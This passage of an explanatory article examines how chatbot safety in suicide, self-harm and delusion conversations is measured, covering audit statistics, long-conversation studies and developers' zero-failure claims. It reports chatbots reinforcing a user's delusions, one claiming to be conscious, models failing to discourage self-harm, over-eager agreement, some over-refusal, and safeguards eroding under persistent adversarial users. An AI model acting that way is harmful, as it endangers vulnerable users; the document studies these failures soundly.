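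All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. One user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a conversation. Another agreed to contact a person, but Ash did not provide a helpline number. Ash calmed the third user without offering resources, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away. Ash may have helped that user even though the study counted the conversation as a failure. A chatbot can also give a helpline number but handle the rest of the conversation badly.

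The paper reports a failure rate of 3 ÷ 800, or 0.38%, among the conversations that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. The others were the 80 that they confirmed and 456 that the classifier had also detected, which they did not review. If all 456 involved a real risk, the failure rate per at-risk conversation was

3 ÷ (80 + 456) = 0.56%.

It was higher if some of the 456 were false alarms. The model also missed three (3.8%) of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed.

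### No failures in 600 conversations

These rates leave out any at-risk conversations that the judge missed. To check for them, the researchers randomly selected 600 of the 20,000 conversations, and clinicians reviewed them without knowing what the judge or classifier had concluded. They found six with suicide or self-injury risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers applied the rule of three and reported an upper bound of

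3 ÷ 600 = 0.5% per conversation.

This is correct, but in 594 of the conversations Ash had no opportunity to fail in this way. Only six tested how it responds to a person at risk. The upper bound on the failure rate in such conversations is

1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 39%.

A chatbot that failed one at-risk person in three would still have a 9% chance of responding correctly in all six conversations.

The paper interprets the same six conversations more cautiously when assessing the judge. The judge flagged all six, and the paper gives a two-sided 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100% for the share of at-risk conversations the judge would catch. The same interval applies to Ash's success rate in providing crisis resources, but the paper reports only the 0.5% bound for failures.

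Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1% of at-risk conversations would require 299 such conversations without a failure. If 1% of all conversations are at risk, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 randomly selected conversations to find that many.

Although the larger audit found three failures in 536 at-risk conversations, it gives a tighter upper bound of about 1.4%. This assumes that the judge found nearly every at-risk conversation and that the 456 unreviewed ones really were at-risk. If a user describes a risk so indirectly that the judge misses it, Ash may miss it too. One user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, which Ash's model recognised but the classifier did not.

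The audit shows that a company can publish a failure rate for its finished product. No other chatbot went through it, so it can't show whether Ash handles real conversations better than its competitors.

### Longer conversations

The prompt tests are short, but some of the deaths linked to chatbots followed months of conversation. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a long conversation history makes models more likely to reinforce delusions. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant, one researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot was claiming to be conscious and helping Lee document evidence for his belief.

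The researchers then gave five models the whole conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it. They followed this with messages from Lee, such as proposals to stop his psychiatric medication or cut off his family. Each model treated the earlier replies as its own. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

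| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The models fell into two groups. Every difference between the groups was statistically significant, and none within a group was. A longer conversation history widened the gap between the groups. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full history, while the safety scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 increased.

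The study covers only one story, and each model answered each message once at each length. Nicholls and colleagues generated five extra replies in each of two cases to see how much the answers varied. Claude's were nearly identical. In response to a message that hinted at suicide, Grok affirmed the idea four times and hedged once. These replies are some evidence that the results are stable, but they cover only two of the 200 combinations.

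*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations. The researchers took 589 excerpts from the chat histories of 18 people who said that chatbots had caused them psychological harm, and had the models write the next replies. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the cases where it should have, compared with 5% for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

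More history also made GPT-5.4 more likely to reinforce delusions, while GPT-5.2 became safer in the study of Lee. Both the models and the experiments differed. A longer history made Lee look more obviously unwell, which gave a careful model more warning signs, whereas Moore and colleagues kept the final part of each conversation the same and only added earlier history.

Simulated users who try to get harmful information can have an even larger effect. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models against a persistent simulated user, using two starting prompts about medical advice and weapons. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% on the first turn to 15–44% by turn 101. A person in distress usually isn't trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, so the decline may not be the same size in conversations about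 suicide.

The choice of simulated user can also change which model looks safer. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations and reports that smaller open models intervened less when a user's distress was part of a delusion. The gap between models disappeared when the user expressed distress alone. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that results for nine chatbots also depended on the user's profile. Newer versions generally behaved better than older ones, except for Grok.

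Replayed conversations may also leave out features of the product. When Moore and colleagues reran the excerpts with GPT-4o, it reinforced delusions in 50% of its replies, compared with 86% in the original conversations, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers had selected excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. But the originals may also have included stored memories or company instructions that the rerun lacked. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares models' raw output with the apps people use, and notes that researchers almost never test the apps.

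### Anthropic's tests of Claude

In December 2025, Anthropic published the results of its own tests on suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often three versions of Claude responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

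The three models look almost equally safe when judged on single messages. Over several turns, Opus 4.1 fell short in 44% of scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 14%. No deaths have been publicly linked to Claude despite these rates, so a clean record can leave out frequent failures. Falling short does not always mean endangering someone, because the tests also penalise Claude for refusing too much or pushing crisis resources too insistently.

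A model can do well on tests for one kind of harm and badly on tests for another. Anthropic also had Claude take over conversations in which older versions might have been too agreeable. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of them, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The company attributes the difference partly to training Haiku to push back more, though users sometimes found its pushback excessive.

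Anthropic wrote and scored these tests itself, and ran them without Claude's system prompt. The results are useful for comparing versions of Claude, but they can't show whether Claude is safer than ChatGPT, because OpenAI's published figures are based on different conversations and standards. The models also change quickly, and by August 2026 Moore and colleagues were testing Opus 4.7.

### A reported 0% without a denominator

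Readers can learn very little from some zero results, even in tests of frequent failures. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for zero or near-zero results in documents that eight AI developers published between January 2025 and August 2026. Three of the selected claims included a count and four did not. Singh found no suitable claim from Mistral.

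These counts come from tests of dangerous capabilities, not from replies to people in crisis. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded in none of 10 attempts at a task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four reverse-engineering challenges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 hacking challenges. If these were random samples of similar attempts or challenges, the upper bounds on the success rates would be 26%, 53% and 21%. The first figure is based on attempts at one task, while the other two are based on challenges. Claude had 30 tries at each challenge, so its result covers 120 tries but only four kinds of problem.

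Microsoft's report on Phi-4-Mini, a small language model, gives a 0% "defect rate" for self-harm but not the number of tests. If there were no failures in 20 independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would be 14%, compared with 0.15% for 2,000 tests. There may also have been some failures, because 4 in 1,000 rounds to 0%.

Readers can sometimes work out the minimum size of a test from other reported results. Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 refused 0% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, without saying how many it received. It also reports that Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075%. If that is a simple proportion, Sonnet's test must have included at least about 1,300 requests, since one refusal in 1,300 is close to 0.075%. If Haiku received the same requests, the upper bound on its refusal rate is no more than about 0.2%.

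Singh looked for zeros, so the audit doesn't show how often developers omit denominators in general. A developer may also have given the denominator elsewhere.

### Do fewer unsafe replies mean fewer deaths?

None of these studies measured whether users later came to harm. Counting unsafe replies instead of deaths assumes the two rise and fall together, but some replies are much more dangerous than others.

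Suppose an invented chatbot has a million at-risk conversations and gives an unsafe reply in 10% of them. In 90,000 of these it merely omits a helpline number, which we will assume causes no deaths. In the other 10,000 it encourages suicide, and each of these replies adds 1 in 1,000 to the person's risk of death. The expected number of deaths caused by unsafe replies is then

10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10.

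An update that halves the unsafe replies by adding helpline numbers would prevent none of these deaths. An update that only stops the chatbot from encouraging suicide would prevent all ten, but it would lower the share of unsafe replies from 10% to just 9%. Tests are therefore more informative about deaths if they report the most dangerous replies separately.

Improvements in tests may also not carry over to real use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) assesses real health conversations from four countries. In all four, the share of high-risk replies rose over three years of ChatGPT upgrades. Users may have brought riskier problems to later versions, so the increase does not show that the models got worse. The researchers scored the replies but did not know what happened to the users.

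The public record gives mixed evidence about the link between a chatbot's bad replies and harm to users. GPT-4o features in many of the lawsuits over deaths, and it did badly in the study of Lee. But Grok did worse, and Nicholls and colleagues note that it has been largely absent from reporting on delusions linked to AI. Since Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT, that absence is only weak evidence that its replies do little harm. The timing of reports is also hard to interpret. The original GPT-4o reinforced delusions in May 2024, but reports of such cases stayed rare for about a year. They increased after updates made the model more eager to please, though public attention was also growing.

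The conversations in DelusionEval come from people who reported harm, which makes its list of unsafe behaviours more credible than one that researchers invented. But without similar conversations from people who came to no harm, we can't tell how much those behaviours raise the risk of harm. Researchers could compare the replies that people received before a suicide attempt with replies to similar people in similar danger who did not attempt suicide. If unsafe replies were much more common in the first group, that would be evidence that they contribute to suicide attempts. Attempts are also more common than deaths, so this study would need fewer users than a study of deaths.

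Until someone does this, tests with identical prompts provide better evidence than a clean record could, though for a narrower claim. Every model is tested with the same simulated users and has the same number of chances to fail, and the researchers see every reply. Differences in user mix, exposure or reporting probability therefore cannot explain a difference in the results. With enough varied prompts, chance is also an unlikely explanation.

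If GPT-5.2 Instant reinforces Lee's delusions much less than Grok 4.1 Fast does, the cause is how the two companies built and configured their models. The test does not show which choices mattered, so Claude's good results are not evidence for Constitutional AI in particular.
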